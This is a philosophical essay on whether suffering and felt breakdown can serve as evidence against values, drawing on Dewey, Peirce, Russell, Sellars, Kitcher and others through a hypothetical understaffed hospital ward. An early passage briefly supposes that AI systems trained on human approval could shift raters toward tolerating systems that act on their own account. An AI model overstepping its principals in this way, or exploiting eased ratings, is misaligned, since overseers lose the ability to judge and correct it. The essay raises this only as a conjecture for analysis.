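# Suffering and felt breakdown as a test of values, and whether AI can distort it

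## What it means for suffering to test a set of values

Pragmatism, a school of philosophy that began in the United States in the 1870s, judges ideas by what happens when people act on them. Its founder, Charles Sanders Peirce, applied it chiefly to belief and scientific method, and John Dewey (1859–1952) extended it to ethics. Dewey watched the United States change from a rural, agricultural society into an urban, industrial one, and he thought his contemporaries had inherited a morality suited to conditions that no longer existed. He wanted a way for people to correct their values as they went along, rather than a better list of principles. He proposed that they treat a value much as a scientist treats a hypothesis, by living by it and seeing how things turn out. If they end up distressed, at odds with one another, or unable to do what they set out to do, they have some evidence against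 the value. It is harder to judge how strong that evidence is, because the people weighing it hold the values being tested.

### The circle

People judge whether things turned out badly by the values they already have. If two families look at the same quiet, compliant child, the family that prizes obedience sees a good result, while the one that prizes independence sees harm. Both find that experience confirms their values.

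According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, Dewey located the warrant for value judgments in human conduct and rejected any standard outside it, whether God's commands, Platonic Forms, pure reason or nature. A value judgment works if it solves the problem people face in their situation better than the alternatives they have imagined or tried. What the problem is depends on how those people describe it. This circularity is a consequence of doing without an external standard, not a mistake in Dewey's theory.

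This need not be a vicious circle, because people hold many values and can use one to check another. A family that prizes obedience may also want the child to do well at school, and may find that a child who never asks questions does badly there. But this kind of check works only where values conflict. If the effects of each value in a set were good by the standards of the others, the set would pass every test its adherents gave it, however miserable they were, provided it also led them to think well of misery.

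AI systems add a circularity of their own, because developers commonly train them on human approval, and the public's use of them may then change what people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term *performative target shift* for the way a system's behavior can alter the standards by which people later judge it. For example, long dealings with AI systems may make people readier to accept systems that act on their own account. If the public then judged such systems less harshly for overstepping, that would not show that the systems had improved, since a rating alone can't distinguish better answers from raters who have become easier to please. Großmann's example is a conjecture, and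 the paper has no measurements to support it, but the argument requires only that such a shift is possible.

Both circles would be broken if some of the evidence came from a source that the values being tested did not influence. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce asked for something similar for beliefs. He compared four ways of settling an opinion. A person can cling to what he already thinks (tenacity), a state or priesthood can impose doctrine and silence dissent (authority), people can talk until they reach whatever seems agreeable to reason (the a priori method), or they can investigate (science). Peirce objected that nobody can apply the first three methods wrongly. If a government judges its way of fixing opinion only by what it already thinks, no result could ever show that the method had gone wrong. Science avoids this problem, he thought, because it lets belief depend on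 "some external permanency", something our thinking does not affect.

Suffering is the obvious candidate for that role in ethics. Nobody decides to be exhausted or afraid, and a creed does not prevent misery by having no place for it. But Peirce wanted something that affects, or might affect, everyone, and that would lead all who reasoned about it long enough to the same conclusion. The people who feel distress grew up with the values in question, and two people in the same conditions may feel differently. Peirce remarked that a man is often most distressed at finding that he believes something his upbringing taught him to detest, and in that case his distress comes from his old values.

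### Dewey's pattern of inquiry

The idea that inquiry starts with a feeling also comes from Peirce. He described doubt as an uneasy and dissatisfied state that we struggle to escape, and he called that struggle inquiry. He compared the irritation of doubt to the irritation of a nerve, which sets off a reflex. Inquiry requires a "real and living doubt", and merely phrasing a sentence as a question is not enough to start it.

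Dewey extended this into a sequence that begins before any doubt arises. People act from habit for most of the day, and the most important habits are customs, which a group passes on to its children. People follow habits largely without noticing, which frees their attention, but habits can last longer than the reasons for them. A people may keep avoiding some food long after forgetting the disaster that convinced them the gods forbade it. They also grow fond of their customs, and the prevailing ideology presents those customs as right. While the habits work, people have little reason to ask whether the values in them are good.

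Then something blocks the habit. The usual means run out, or circumstances change and the old routine starts to have disturbing results, or groups with different customs get in each other's way. At this point people feel that something is wrong but can't yet state the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists doubt, confusion, apprehension, frustration, distress, anger and conflict among the forms this feeling takes. Dewey makes the same point about knowledge in *Essays in Experimental Logic* (1916), where he argues that reflection follows an earlier social, emotional or practical stage of experience that nobody could call knowledge without straining the word. This report uses *felt breakdown* to mean the unease, distress, anger or frustration people feel before anyone has described the problem.

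Next, people try to describe what is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who comes to a deep ditch on her way to a lake. She might describe her problem as needing to jump across or needing to build a bridge. Either description is already half a solution, and leads her to look for facts, such as how wide the ditch is and whether there is a log nearby. Once she has described the problem completely, as dragging this log to the narrowest place and walking over it, she has solved it. Descriptions can also be wrong, so a thoughtful doctor whose treatment fails may question the diagnosis instead of only prescribing something else. And people tend to settle for the first description that lets them proceed, since the natural tendency of man, according to *Essays in Experimental Logic*, is "to cut inquiry as short as possible".

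Dewey regarded deliberation as a thought experiment in which we test a proposed solution by imagining its consequences. The walker imagines crossing the log to reach the lake. The log is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and the bear on the far side looks hungry, so she now wants to reach the lake less. Dewey emphasized cases like this because they show that thinking about means can change the end, rather than merely find a route to a fixed goal.

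After testing a choice in imagination, we try it in practice, and Dewey's account of value judgments explains what that trial tests. He distinguished *valuing*, which is liking, seeking or avoiding something, from *evaluation*, which is judging whether the thing is worth liking or seeking. A child who jumps up and down at the sight of an ice cream values it. An adult who gets a stomach ache from ice cream and wonders whether to give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind is evaluating. If she settles on the lactose-free kind, her judgment amounts to a prediction that buying it will have certain consequences and that she will value them. She tests that prediction by trying some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes this kind of judgment as "try it, you'll like it".

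She makes two predictions, one about whether the stomach ache will stop and one about whether she will value the result. The first concerns causes, and a bystander could check it, but only her own valuing can settle the second. It matters that she commits to both beforehand. Großmann similarly argues that people who evaluate AI systems must specify in advance what a system's makers intended. Otherwise any bad outcome could count afterwards as proof that the system departed from that intention, and the charge could never fail. For Dewey, even a judgment that has passed its trial stays provisional, because circumstances change and nobody knows how the untried alternatives would have gone.

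The circle returns when people judge the result, because they need values to judge it. Dewey conceded that appraisal eventually stops at "the brute act of holding something dear". He replied that people may later question what they now hold dear without question, perhaps because of what happened when they acted on it. His account doesn't escape the circle, but it leaves no value permanently exempt from question. Whether people do question their values depends on whether something disturbs them, so the account relies heavily on felt breakdown.

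Dewey's mature statement of the theory, *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), separates the disruption of a practice from the judgment that there is a problem, though the word "problem" can mean either. Brown's *The Concept of “Situation” in John Dewey’s Logic and Philosophy of Science* explains a *situation* as the background of a practice, including everything relevant to it, however distant in space or time. For a basketball game, that includes the players, the court, the rules and the training. A situation is *indeterminate* when a disturbance in its parts has disordered or stopped the practice. It becomes *problematic* when somebody judges that there is a problem to look into, which begins the inquiry. Writers on Dewey often use *problematic situation* more loosely, for the whole state of affairs in which something blocks habitual action and people must work out what is wrong and what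 to do. This looser usage is harmless as long as one remembers that the block comes before the judgment.

People feel that a situation is unsettled in the same way that players feel that a game is tense. On Brown's reading, such a feeling is an affective state without cognitive content, so it can't be true or false. But the judgment that something is wrong can be false. Dewey allowed for a "mania of doubting", and a familiar example would be someone who goes back six times to check the front door. She really does feel unsure, even though the door is locked.

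Dewey and Peirce also differ over when inquiry is finished. For Peirce, it ends when doubt ends, and a firm false belief ends doubt as well as a true one does. He recognised that a person might therefore pick a comfortable answer and keep repeating it. If a man could avoid everything that might change his mind for his whole life, Peirce did not see what anyone could say against him. But he expected other people to make this difficult, because sooner or later the man would notice that his neighbours think differently and that their opinions may be as good as his own. Neighbours who always agreed with him would not have this effect. As Brown reads Dewey, inquiry succeeds only when people have removed the disturbance and the practice works again, perhaps in a changed form, so someone who feels better while the disturbance remains has given up the inquiry before finishing it.

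### The signal chain

None of this is unique to ethics. Brown stresses in *John Dewey's Logic of Science* that, for Dewey, scientific inquiry grew out of everyday inquiry and differs from it only in degree, being more precise, more systematic and further from immediate need. Dewey supposed, for instance, that astronomy began with herders and farmers who had to time their breeding and sowing. But the comparison makes ethics look a little better than it should, because astronomers acquired instruments and could check one against another. People who test a value by living under it are themselves the instruments, and what others learn of the result has already passed through several stages.

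The *signal chain* from trouble to evidence has four parts: the condition people are in, what they feel, how they describe it, and what they report.

On a hypothetical hospital ward, the nurses prize endurance. They admire a colleague who works a double shift without complaint and think a little less of one who asks for relief. They are exhausted, they make errors, and one after another they resign. The condition is that too few nurses work too many hours. The feeling is exhaustion, perhaps with some dread before a night shift. The description is what a nurse makes of that feeling. She may conclude that the nurses are overworked, or she may judge herself by the ward's familiar standard and conclude that she is not as tough as the others. The report is what she tells her manager or the box she ticks on the staff survey, which is what the hospital's management sees.

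Any one of these links can change while the other three stay the same. If the hospital hires enough nurses, the condition improves, but for some weeks the staff may still feel worn out, describe the ward as overloaded and report it as such. If the hospital hires nobody and hands out stimulants, the nurses stop feeling tired, but they can still count the patients, so they still describe the ward as short of staff and tick that box. A talk on resilience might change only the description. The ward is still short of nurses, and they are still exhausted and still tick "very tired", but they now blame the tiredness on their own weakness. And if the survey stops being anonymous, the report alone can become more positive, while everyone on the ward still knows what is wrong.

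A change at one stage usually affects others. A nurse who has come to think of herself as weak will probably complain less, and a nurse on stimulants may in time forget that the rota was ever a difficulty. This makes it hard for someone who sees only the final reports to tell what caused them to change. *Reported satisfaction* is what people say or click about how content they are, as distinct from how they feel or how they fare. It could rise because of the new staff, the stimulants, the talk or the loss of anonymity. Only the new staff would have done anything about the trouble. The other measures leave the ward with a *suppressed signal*, meaning that a feeling, description or report of trouble has gone but the condition behind it remains.

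Distress can also have a cause other than failing values. For example, an agency that rents out temporary nurses might spread alarm on a ward that was running well. The complaints that followed would be a *manufactured signal*, meaning distress or complaint caused by someone who gains from it rather than by a failure of the values it seems to count against.

Errors and resignations are useful here because measuring them doesn't depend on anyone's account of how they feel. A pharmacist can count wrong doses, and a personnel office can count departures. Both counts still have to be interpreted. A ward that prizes endurance may explain the departures as weak nurses weeding themselves out. It will have more difficulty explaining away the wrong doses, because there its commitment to endurance conflicts with its wish for patients to recover.

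Dewey would have the ward try a change, such as capping the length of shifts, and predict that errors will fall, nurses will stay, and the staff will think better of the ward. The pharmacist and the personnel office can determine whether errors and departures fell. But the senior nurses may think the rested ward is soft. They would then be assuming the value of endurance when they judged the results, so the change would not have tested that value.

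### Three kinds of independence

The nurses' exhaustion may offer a way out of that circle, depending on how independent it is of the ward's values. "Independent" has at least three senses that are easy to confuse.

*Independence of occurrence* means that the feeling arises whether or not the prevailing values predict or permit it. The nurses' exhaustion comes as close to this as any feeling does, since the ward's code doesn't permit them to be tired and they are tired anyway. In *What is a Situation?*, Burke reads Dewey as making a claim that sounds even stronger. On this reading, the distinction between appearance and reality doesn't apply to whether an appearance occurs, because anyone who denies that it occurs has to identify it and so concedes that it does. Burke then identifies Dewey's situations with the surface of experience, and Brown objects that situations contain things, such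 as teachers and books, that have much beneath the surface. Their dispute matters less here than the limits of the argument, which shows that a feeling occurs but not what caused it. A nurse's shame at asking for relief is as undeniable as her exhaustion, but the ward produced the shame. Independence of occurrence depends on a feeling's causes, so it has to be established separately for each feeling.

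A feeling has *independence of content* if people can identify what it is about without relying on a theory of value. The pain of touching a hot stove is fairly independent in this sense, because there are few plausible rival accounts of what it is about. Exhaustion is less so. The nurse needs no theory to know that she is tired, but she must work out whether her tiredness is about the staffing or about her age, her marriage or a lack of grit, and to do that she will probably draw on some notion of what a hospital may fairly ask of a nurse. If Brown is right that the felt quality of a situation has no cognitive content, the content comes only with the description, which is where the ward's values are most likely to influence it.

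*Independence of authority* is the most demanding of the three. A feeling has it if it counts against a value without any further value premise. A feeling can have the other two kinds of independence and still lack this one. A runner's legs burn in the last mile whatever she thinks of running, and she knows exactly what the pain is about, but she does not take it as an objection to the sport. Authority would also be of little use without content, since the ward could not tell whether the exhaustion counted against endurance, night work or nursing altogether. Concluding from the nurses' exhaustion that the ward should prize endurance less seems to require a premise such as "work ought not to wear people out like this", which the ward would dispute. Dewey's treatment of pleasure suggests how he would have handled the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted pleasure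 as a sign of the good but would not take it at face value, because good and bad people take pleasure in different things. If distress is evidence in the same way, the nurses' exhaustion gives the ward a reason to examine its admiration for endurance, but not yet a reason to give it up.

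## Philosophical arguments over whether distress counts before it is interpreted

Philosophers disagree about whether the nurses' exhaustion alone gives the ward any reason to reconsider its admiration for endurance. Some think suffering comes from outside people's values, so it can count against those values before anyone interprets it. Others think a feeling becomes evidence only when someone interprets it, and that people do so using the values they already hold.

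### Doubt in the situation

Dewey thought that a situation itself can be doubtful, and that a person who doubts for good reason is responding to it. In *Logic*, he warned against tracing doubt to an isolated mind, because the surroundings are as much a part of inquiry as the inquirer. *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation* (Eames, 1961) recounts an exchange with the philosopher Philip Rice in which Dewey used the example of a toothache. The pain and the person's knowledge of it both occur in one person, but a dentist can look at the tooth, and Dewey denied that the observation was private.

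On this view, the exhaustion on the ward is part of an arrangement in which too few nurses do too much work. Only the nurses feel the exhaustion, but anyone can inspect the arrangement, so their distress is evidence about the arrangement as well as about them.

Bertrand Russell attacked this part of the theory in his essay *Dewey's New Logic* (1939). If inquiry starts with doubt and succeeds when the doubt has gone, then anything that removes doubt should count as success. Russell observed that suicide would do this very effectively, yet Dewey would not accept it as a method. Russell therefore asked what Dewey could mean by a "need for doubt". *RUSSELLING_THE_DOUBT* (2022), an online page of notes on the dispute, reproduces Russell's own answer, which uses the example of adding up accounts. If you add up your accounts twice and get two totals, you need to doubt, but only because you believe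 there is a right total. If there were no right total, your doubting would only be a psychological fact about you.

The same argument applies to the ward. If there is no fact about how a hospital should treat its nurses, the only problem is that they feel tired, and stimulants would solve it.

Dewey replied in *Propositions, Warranted Assertibility, and Truth* (1941) that Russell had turned a doubtful situation into a personal doubt, and then into private discomfort, so that Dewey seemed to equate truth with feeling better. Dewey said that by satisfaction he meant meeting the conditions of the problem. Stimulants fail by that standard because they leave the ward short of nurses.

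This answers the point about suicide, but it answers the point about the accounts only where people agree on what the problem is. Two bookkeepers agree that the totals should match, but the nurses and their manager may disagree about whether the ward has too few staff or staff who are too soft, and what counts as a solution depends on which description they accept. Russell made a related point in *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945). Dewey had defined inquiry as turning an indeterminate situation into a unified whole, and Russell remarked that a drill sergeant does this with a crowd of recruits. The resulting regiment may well be contented, but we cannot determine from Dewey's definition whether the sergeant has solved the recruits' problem or his own.

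Russell also complained that a situation, as Dewey described it, could not "embrace less than the whole universe", since everything is connected to something else. Brown answers that Dewey meant a "contextual whole", which includes only what bears on the activity under way. That seems right as a reading of Dewey, but somebody then has to say what the activity is. The tired nurses are a sign of failure if the activity is looking after patients, but they may be a sign that the training has begun to work if it is turning out nurses who can endure anything. If the doubt is in the situation, distress is about something outside the sufferer's head, but the feeling alone does not identify what it is about.

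### Suffering that presses on people

Theodor Adorno, a German philosopher of the Frankfurt School, made a bolder claim than Dewey's. In *Negative Dialectics* (1966), he described suffering as something objective that weighs on the subject. He argued that social conditions help produce even a person's cry of pain, which seems to be the most private thing about her. He concluded that giving voice to suffering is a condition of all truth. He also thought that we learn from the bodily part of suffering that suffering ought not to exist and that things should be different.

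The first half of this is plausible. A warehouse packer's back hurts the way it does because of the height of the shelves and the pace of the line, whether or not he has opinions about either. But the second half conflates the claim that this pain ought not to exist with the claim that this way of organising work ought not to exist. To end his pain, the packer might want lower shelves, a different job or a better mattress. And if social conditions shape how people express suffering, then the ward's values shape how the nurses express theirs, which makes that expression less independent as evidence than Adorno's first claim suggested.

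Axel Honneth, who inherited Adorno's tradition, tried to say more exactly what some kinds of suffering are about. *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992) argues that people can think well of themselves only if others recognise them, through love, legal rights, and esteem for what they contribute. The corresponding harms are violence, exclusion from rights, and contempt. The shame and anger people feel when harmed in these ways can show them that someone has withheld recognition. Honneth drew on Dewey's theory that feelings arise when an action meets an unexpected obstacle. A nurse whose manager reads out her sick days in front of colleagues may feel humiliated long before she has any views on employees' rights.

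Honneth held that whether shame turns into a political conviction depends on the person's surroundings, especially on whether a social movement has supplied ways of putting it into words. The obstacle the nurse meets also depends on a view about what people owe one another, because she expected her manager to treat her with some respect and the manager didn't. A nurse who expected to be read out like this might feel little. Feelings of disrespect can therefore show that a ward is violating standards its nurses hold, but they can't show that those standards are right.

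Cheryl Misak, a Canadian philosopher in Peirce's tradition, used a wider notion of experience. In *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000), she counts as experience whatever impinges on us and resists our will, including moral reactions. Someone who has learned to approve of beating children may still find it cruel when she sees it done, and she can't decide not to react that way. Misak argues that a person who really believes something, and doesn't merely cling to it, must let such experience count against it. She adds that anyone who wants true beliefs must also take other people's experience seriously, because that experience is evidence too.

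Misak's argument is the best one for letting distress count, because it rests on what it takes to have a belief and doesn't require agreement about what is good. If the staff on a ward believe endurance is good but refuse to listen to exhausted nurses, they can recognise the fault themselves. The argument gives them a reason to listen, but it doesn't establish what they should conclude from what they hear. Misak accepts that reactions we can't control can be mistaken. A man brought up to think of another race as dirty may feel disgust when someone of that race sits beside him, and be unable to stop however much he wants to.

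### The argument against the given

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked what he called the myth of the given. The given was supposed to be experience that depends on nothing else we know and supports the rest of what we know. Sellars argued that nothing could do both. He showed that three claims about sensing a patch of red, each of which many empiricists had accepted, cannot all be true. Restated in terms of pain, the claims are:

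1. If someone feels a pain, she thereby knows, without inferring it, that she is in pain.
2. Nobody has to learn how to feel pain.
3. People do have to learn how to know facts such as "this is a pain", because knowing a fact involves classifying things.

The first and second claims together imply that people can know a fact of this kind without having learned to, which contradicts the third. Sellars kept the second and third and gave up the first. On his view, a newborn baby feels pain when a nurse pricks its heel, but it does not yet know that the sensation is a pain rather than a noise or a color.

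This matters because evidence has to support some claims and count against others. The sentence "I am exhausted because of the double shifts" can count against the claim that double shifts do no harm, but a dull ache can't contradict a claim. Sellars thought that even the simplest observation depends on other knowledge. Someone's report that "this is green" has authority only if she knows that, in ordinary light, her saying so is a good sign that something green is there.

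Burke reads Dewey as holding that nobody can deny that an appearance occurs. He compares this to Descartes's argument that he could not doubt his own thinking, and says it offers an "epistemological foundation". Sellars's argument counts against treating it as a foundation. If a person must identify an appearance in order to deny it, she needs concepts that she had to learn. Dewey may not have wanted such a foundation, since Brown points out that Dewey rejected the idea of immediate knowledge and held that nobody can state a situation as such.

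Sellars did not deny that sensations occur, so the baby's pain is still real on his account. The baby cannot use its pain as evidence, but adults who know what causes pain in babies can, just as people who know about fire can use smoke as evidence. Likewise, a doctor who knows what lost sleep does to people can connect the nurses' exhaustion to the rota without first deciding whether endurance is a virtue. Sellars showed that we can learn nothing from a feeling without concepts, but he did not show that the concepts must be moral ones. Bodily distress with well-understood causes therefore keeps some independence of content. Humiliation and alienation keep much less, because people can hardly describe them without saying what someone owed them.

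Dewey's own theory has a related weakness. Eames asks how it gets from feeling to thought, or from valuing to evaluation. If the two differ in kind, Dewey becomes a realist and has to explain how our ideas about value agree with values that existed before we thought about them. If they differ only in degree, he is left with one of two positions he rejected. Either everything is immediate feeling to some degree, which makes the theory subjectivism, or everything is thought to some degree, which makes it a form of idealism in which thought makes up all of reality.

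Some of Dewey's writings sharply separate enjoying something from appraising it, while others say that enjoyment passes "insensibly" into appraisal. In a 1949 footnote he conceded that some of his earlier work had separated them too much, and he called valuing and evaluation phases of one development. Eames thinks Dewey can safely hold this position if he puts more weight on his view that everything in experience is connected to other things. On that view, a feeling gets its meaning only from what produced it and what it leads to. Dewey's example was a child whom adults teach to call some of its states anger and others fear by showing it what follows from each. This avoids the dilemma, but it is a problem for anyone who hoped that distress could be understood without interpretation. If a feeling's causes and effects make it the feeling it is, then nobody, including the person who has it,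 can fully know what it is about until someone has traced them.

Elizabeth Anderson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Dewey's ethics, stresses that people have to diagnose the problematic features of a situation rather than find them ready-made. But Eames notes that a felt disturbance may never lead to a diagnosis; people can be uneasy for years without asking why.

### Whether pain is bad in itself

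Perhaps distress can count without being about anything. When a man burns his hand, the burn is bad for him, and his agony seems bad too. If pain is bad in itself, every pain gives someone a reason to stop it, whatever the prevailing values are, and distress would have a little authority of its own.

Whether distress counts before it is interpreted depends partly on what makes pain unpleasant. *Evaluativists* such as David Bain think an unpleasant pain represents that something is happening in a part of the body and that it is bad for the person. *Imperativists* such as Colin Klein think a pain is more like an order, such as "don't put weight on that ankle". A representation can be false, as when an amputee feels pain in a foot he no longer has, whereas an order is neither true nor false. But an order motivates only people who accept the authority of whoever gives it, and Klein thinks we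 ordinarily accept the authority of our bodies.

Both sides have tried to explain *pain asymbolia*, a rare condition that the neurologists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described in 1928. After certain kinds of brain damage, patients say that they feel pain when a doctor pricks or pinches them, but they don't seem to mind. Some smile, and some offer the other hand. Many also ignore threats, such as a raised fist. The philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded that their pains lack a component that ordinary pains have. Klein argues that their pains are normal, but that the patients have stopped caring about their bodies and so ignore the order that pain gives them. Bain combines the two explanations in *Pains That Don't Hurt* (2014). He argues that the patients' pains no longer present the damage as bad because the patients no longer care about their bodies.

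On any of these accounts, a person can feel pain without minding it, and experiments with placebos and hypnosis also suggest this. So the sensation alone cannot count against anything. If evaluativists are right, what counts is an evaluation, and if imperativists are right, it is a command together with the person's concern for her body. But neither is one of the ward's values. A nurse with aching feet experiences standing as bad for her, however highly she values endurance. Pain of this kind involves some valuing, but it is largely independent of the values being tested, and someone trying to escape Dewey's circle needs that independence.

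If the unpleasantness of pain is a message about damage, as evaluativism holds, then a painkiller removes the message and leaves the damage. Hilla Jacobson (2013) objects in *Killing the Messenger* that the theory makes taking a painkiller seem as pointless as shooting a messenger, although taking one is usually sensible. The natural explanation for this is that the experience is itself bad to have.

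But if pain is bad in itself, then someone has a reason to relieve it. The hospital could do that by hiring nurses or by handing out pills, and if both work, the badness of the pain is no reason to prefer one over the other. To get from "this hurts, and that is bad" to "we should prize endurance less", people on the ward also have to know that its values are causing the pain, and to judge that what the ward gains from those values isn't worth the pain. That judgment is needed because surgery also causes suffering, and people don't treat that as a case against surgery.

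### The distress of people losing privilege

Suppose the hospital does cap the nurses' shifts. The senior doctors can no longer call a nurse at any hour and expect her to come, and some of them feel humiliated. They sleep badly, lose their tempers and dread coming to work. A researcher who measured only how bad people felt might find that these doctors feel as bad as the nurses did a year earlier. Yet most people would say that the nurses' distress counted against the old arrangement, and that the doctors' distress counts much less, or not at all, against the new one.

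Politics has many conflicts of this kind. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, compares the frustration of people excluded by traditional gender rules with that of white nationalists who feel threatened by immigrants. Nancy Fraser had raised a similar problem for Honneth in *Recognition without Ethics?* (2001). Racist beliefs support some poor white people's self-esteem by letting them look down on others. If damage to self-esteem were enough to make a complaint just, these people would have a just complaint if they lost those beliefs.

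The two kinds of distress have different causes. The nurses would be exhausted whatever they believed, whereas the doctors feel humiliated only because they believe that nurses owe them deference. In the terms used earlier, the exhaustion has independence of occurrence and the humiliation lacks it. This difference is real, and we can identify it without a moral theory, but it doesn't separate good complaints from bad ones in the way most people would want. Fuerstein describes how women's dissatisfaction in the twentieth century grew as cities and office jobs opened up other lives to them, and also as they argued about equality and fairness. Much of that distress depended on new values, yet it could support a good complaint. A slaveholder's family that loses its income may go hungry, which is as bodily a form of distress as exhaustion, but its complaint could still be a bad one.

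A more modest reply is that distress gives us reason to investigate but doesn't settle the outcome. Dewey made a similar point about desire when he said that the fact that people desire something "only raises the question of its desirability". By the same reasoning, the fact that people can't bear something raises the question of whether they should have to. We would listen to both the doctors and the nurses, and their matching feelings wouldn't be a problem because nobody would have drawn a conclusion from them yet.

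This reply keeps what was convincing in Misak's argument, and it has little downside when there is time to hear everyone. But time is limited, so people have to decide whose complaint to take up first and when to stop. They can't decide this from distress alone, since the loudest complaint may come from whoever is most used to getting their way.

### Kitcher's conversations and reviews

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, who takes up Dewey's project of making moral progress more deliberate, has tried to supply the missing procedure in his book *Moral Progress* (2021). Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* explains the view behind his method. Kitcher thinks our ancestors invented morality as a tool to extend limited human sympathy. On this view, there are no moral truths waiting to be discovered, and people make progress by overcoming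 the problems they run into.

Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists the eleven principles that make up Kitcher's method. A situation is problematic on the face of it if anyone resents the fact that accepted morality permits it. This condition is easy to meet, and the doctors on the ward meet it as easily as the nurses. Kitcher treats a complaint as urgent if a group would choose to look into it, provided the group represented every perspective, had the best information and began with some sympathy for the people complaining. The next step is what he calls an ideal conversation, in which representatives of everyone with a stake listen to one another and put forward nothing that conflicts with the best information available. People are justified in taking a situation to be problematic only if such a conversation would conclude that it is. A change counts as progress if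 people would keep it through an endless series of further such conversations.

In Kitcher's method, then, distress can start an inquiry but cannot settle it. The doctors would have to defend their old privilege to nurses who had described what it was like, and the doctors could use only claims that fit the evidence on errors and resignations. They might fail, but if they do, it will be because the conversation required them to take the nurses' lives as seriously as their own. That is a moral requirement, and Kitcher builds it into the rules before the conversation starts.

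Kellogg doubts that talk does as much as Kitcher supposes, because people's preferences rest on habits that argument alone seldom shifts. Nobody invited the campaigners for women's suffrage to converse, and they pushed against men who thought women too delicate to vote. Kellogg argues that the debate over assisted dying in the United States was stuck on whether a death was suicide or homicide until Jack Kevorkian's prosecution and his conviction in 1999 brought other considerations into it. If this is right, people often see what a complaint is about only after a fight. It is then hard to know in advance what an ideal conversation would conclude, since nobody has held one and the people who would take part don't yet think as they would afterwards.

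Resentment also can't start an inquiry when nobody feels it. Kitcher calls the worst version of this *false consciousness*, in which a community holds that some ways of life suit one group but not another, and the excluded group agrees. Its members may have an *adaptive preference*, meaning one they have lowered or reshaped to fit poor options. Kitcher argues that societies should periodically review such restrictions even if nobody has complained.

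*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) argues that Kitcher isn't entitled to this answer. It interprets him as a *pure proceduralist*, someone who thinks a change is progress solely because the right procedure produced it, just as the result of a fair bet is fair whoever wins. It then asks what could oblige people to hold a review when no one has raised a problem.

One possible answer is that the accepted beliefs have a bad origin, since men shaped them and women had little say. But beliefs with bad origins can survive scrutiny, and women might reply that they would have reached the same view in complete freedom. Another is that beliefs formed this way probably fail to match the moral truth, but Kitcher has said that there is no moral truth outside the procedure. A third, which the article takes from Allen Buchanan, is that people who defer too much to authority risk doing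 or suffering harm. But calling the result a harm requires a standard that the procedure has not supplied. The article concludes that a pure proceduralist must either give up the duty to hold reviews or accept a standard from outside the procedure. It favors giving up the duty, arguing that people almost always learn that something is morally wrong by being told.

The objection is partly right, but it equates an absence of complaints with an absence of distress. A nurse who blames her tiredness on her own weakness will not complain, but she is still tired. Kitcher's rule for the reviews partly allows for this, because people applying it judge how urgent a review is by estimating the suffering and confinement a restriction would cause if it proved unjustified. A review of the ward could therefore look for exhaustion, errors and resignations without waiting for anyone to object.

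The objection is much harder to answer when people neither complain nor feel distress. Someone may never have imagined the life that custom closed to her, and may be cheerful. A reviewer who says she is still worse off cannot infer this from her feelings and must be relying on some view of what a good life includes. Kitcher speaks of "a limitation felt as a confinement", but if nobody feels the limitation, the argument no longer rests on distress.

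### Equality as a premise

Rahel Jaeggi, a German philosopher who commented on Kitcher's lectures, has tried to distinguish good responses to trouble from bad ones without relying on such a view. In *Progress and Regression*, which appeared in English in 2025, she defines progress as a way of changing, with no set goal. A society makes progress when it learns from its experience and solves its problems in a way that enriches its understanding. It regresses when it fails to learn and shuts out experience. Since societies have different problems, and a problem may have several solutions, they need not all develop toward the same end. Jaeggi hopes this account will let her condemn Nazism and welcome the end of slavery without treating Western countries as the standard for everyone else.

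Fuerstein argues that each of her terms brings back the values she wanted to do without. *Learning* usually means coming to believe something true or well supported. Voters who want mass deportations say they have learned from the failure of immigration. Anyone who replies that they have unlearned something has to say they are wrong about the facts or about what immigrants deserve. An *expanded understanding* has the same difficulty, since people can expand their view of the world by adding falsehoods to it. So does the term *problems*, since people who oppress others have problems too.

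Jaeggi's book answers this by arguing that right-wing movements depend on denying reality. For example, they cling to the idea that traditional roles for men and women are natural after changes in family life have shown that they are not. The argument has some merit, since people with very different values could recognise that a hospital has gone wrong if it responds to its nurses' complaints by no longer counting medication errors. But Fuerstein points out that someone can accept that traditional roles are a human invention, and so deny no fact, yet still think that society would be better for keeping them. To call that view regressive, Jaeggi would need a claim about what sort of society people should want.

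Dewey, as Fuerstein reads him, openly makes a claim of that kind. He measures progress by an outcome Fuerstein calls *deep satisfaction*, which is contentment with the social order among people who have thought about it carefully, are well informed and sympathise with one another. This is very different from reported satisfaction. Neither a nurse who ticks "satisfied" because she has heard that good nurses don't mind, nor a doctor who is happy because he has never wondered what his calls do to the people he wakes, would count as deeply satisfied.

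The same conditions are supposed to deal with white nationalists, who are also frustrated. The Deweyan predicts that they would give up their program if they talked honestly with the people it targets, or had accurate information about immigrants and crime. Fuerstein calls this a hypothesis, and part of it is, since well-informed people who talked regularly with immigrants might still want them gone. The other part is closer to a stipulation, because a man who sympathised with immigrants as his equals would already have given up much of what makes him a white nationalist. Fuerstein says the theory depends on a substantive value of equality, though readers who find Dewey's idea of community too ambitious can substitute a thinner principle of reciprocity. Either way, a principle about how people should treat one another separates the frustrations that call for change from those that don't.

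Jaeggi therefore faces a dilemma. If her theory includes liberal values, it can support the judgments she wants to make within a society, but it will also rank societies against one another. A Deweyan comparing Sweden and Pakistan, for example, would say that a system that keeps women down ignores frustrations that would come out if they could speak freely and as equals. Fuerstein notes that only one of the top ten countries on the United Nations index of gender inequality lies outside the West as usually defined. He calls the result *weak hegemony*, a claim to moral superiority without conquest. If her theory leaves liberal values out, it avoids ranking societies but can no longer support the judgments she wants to make within them.

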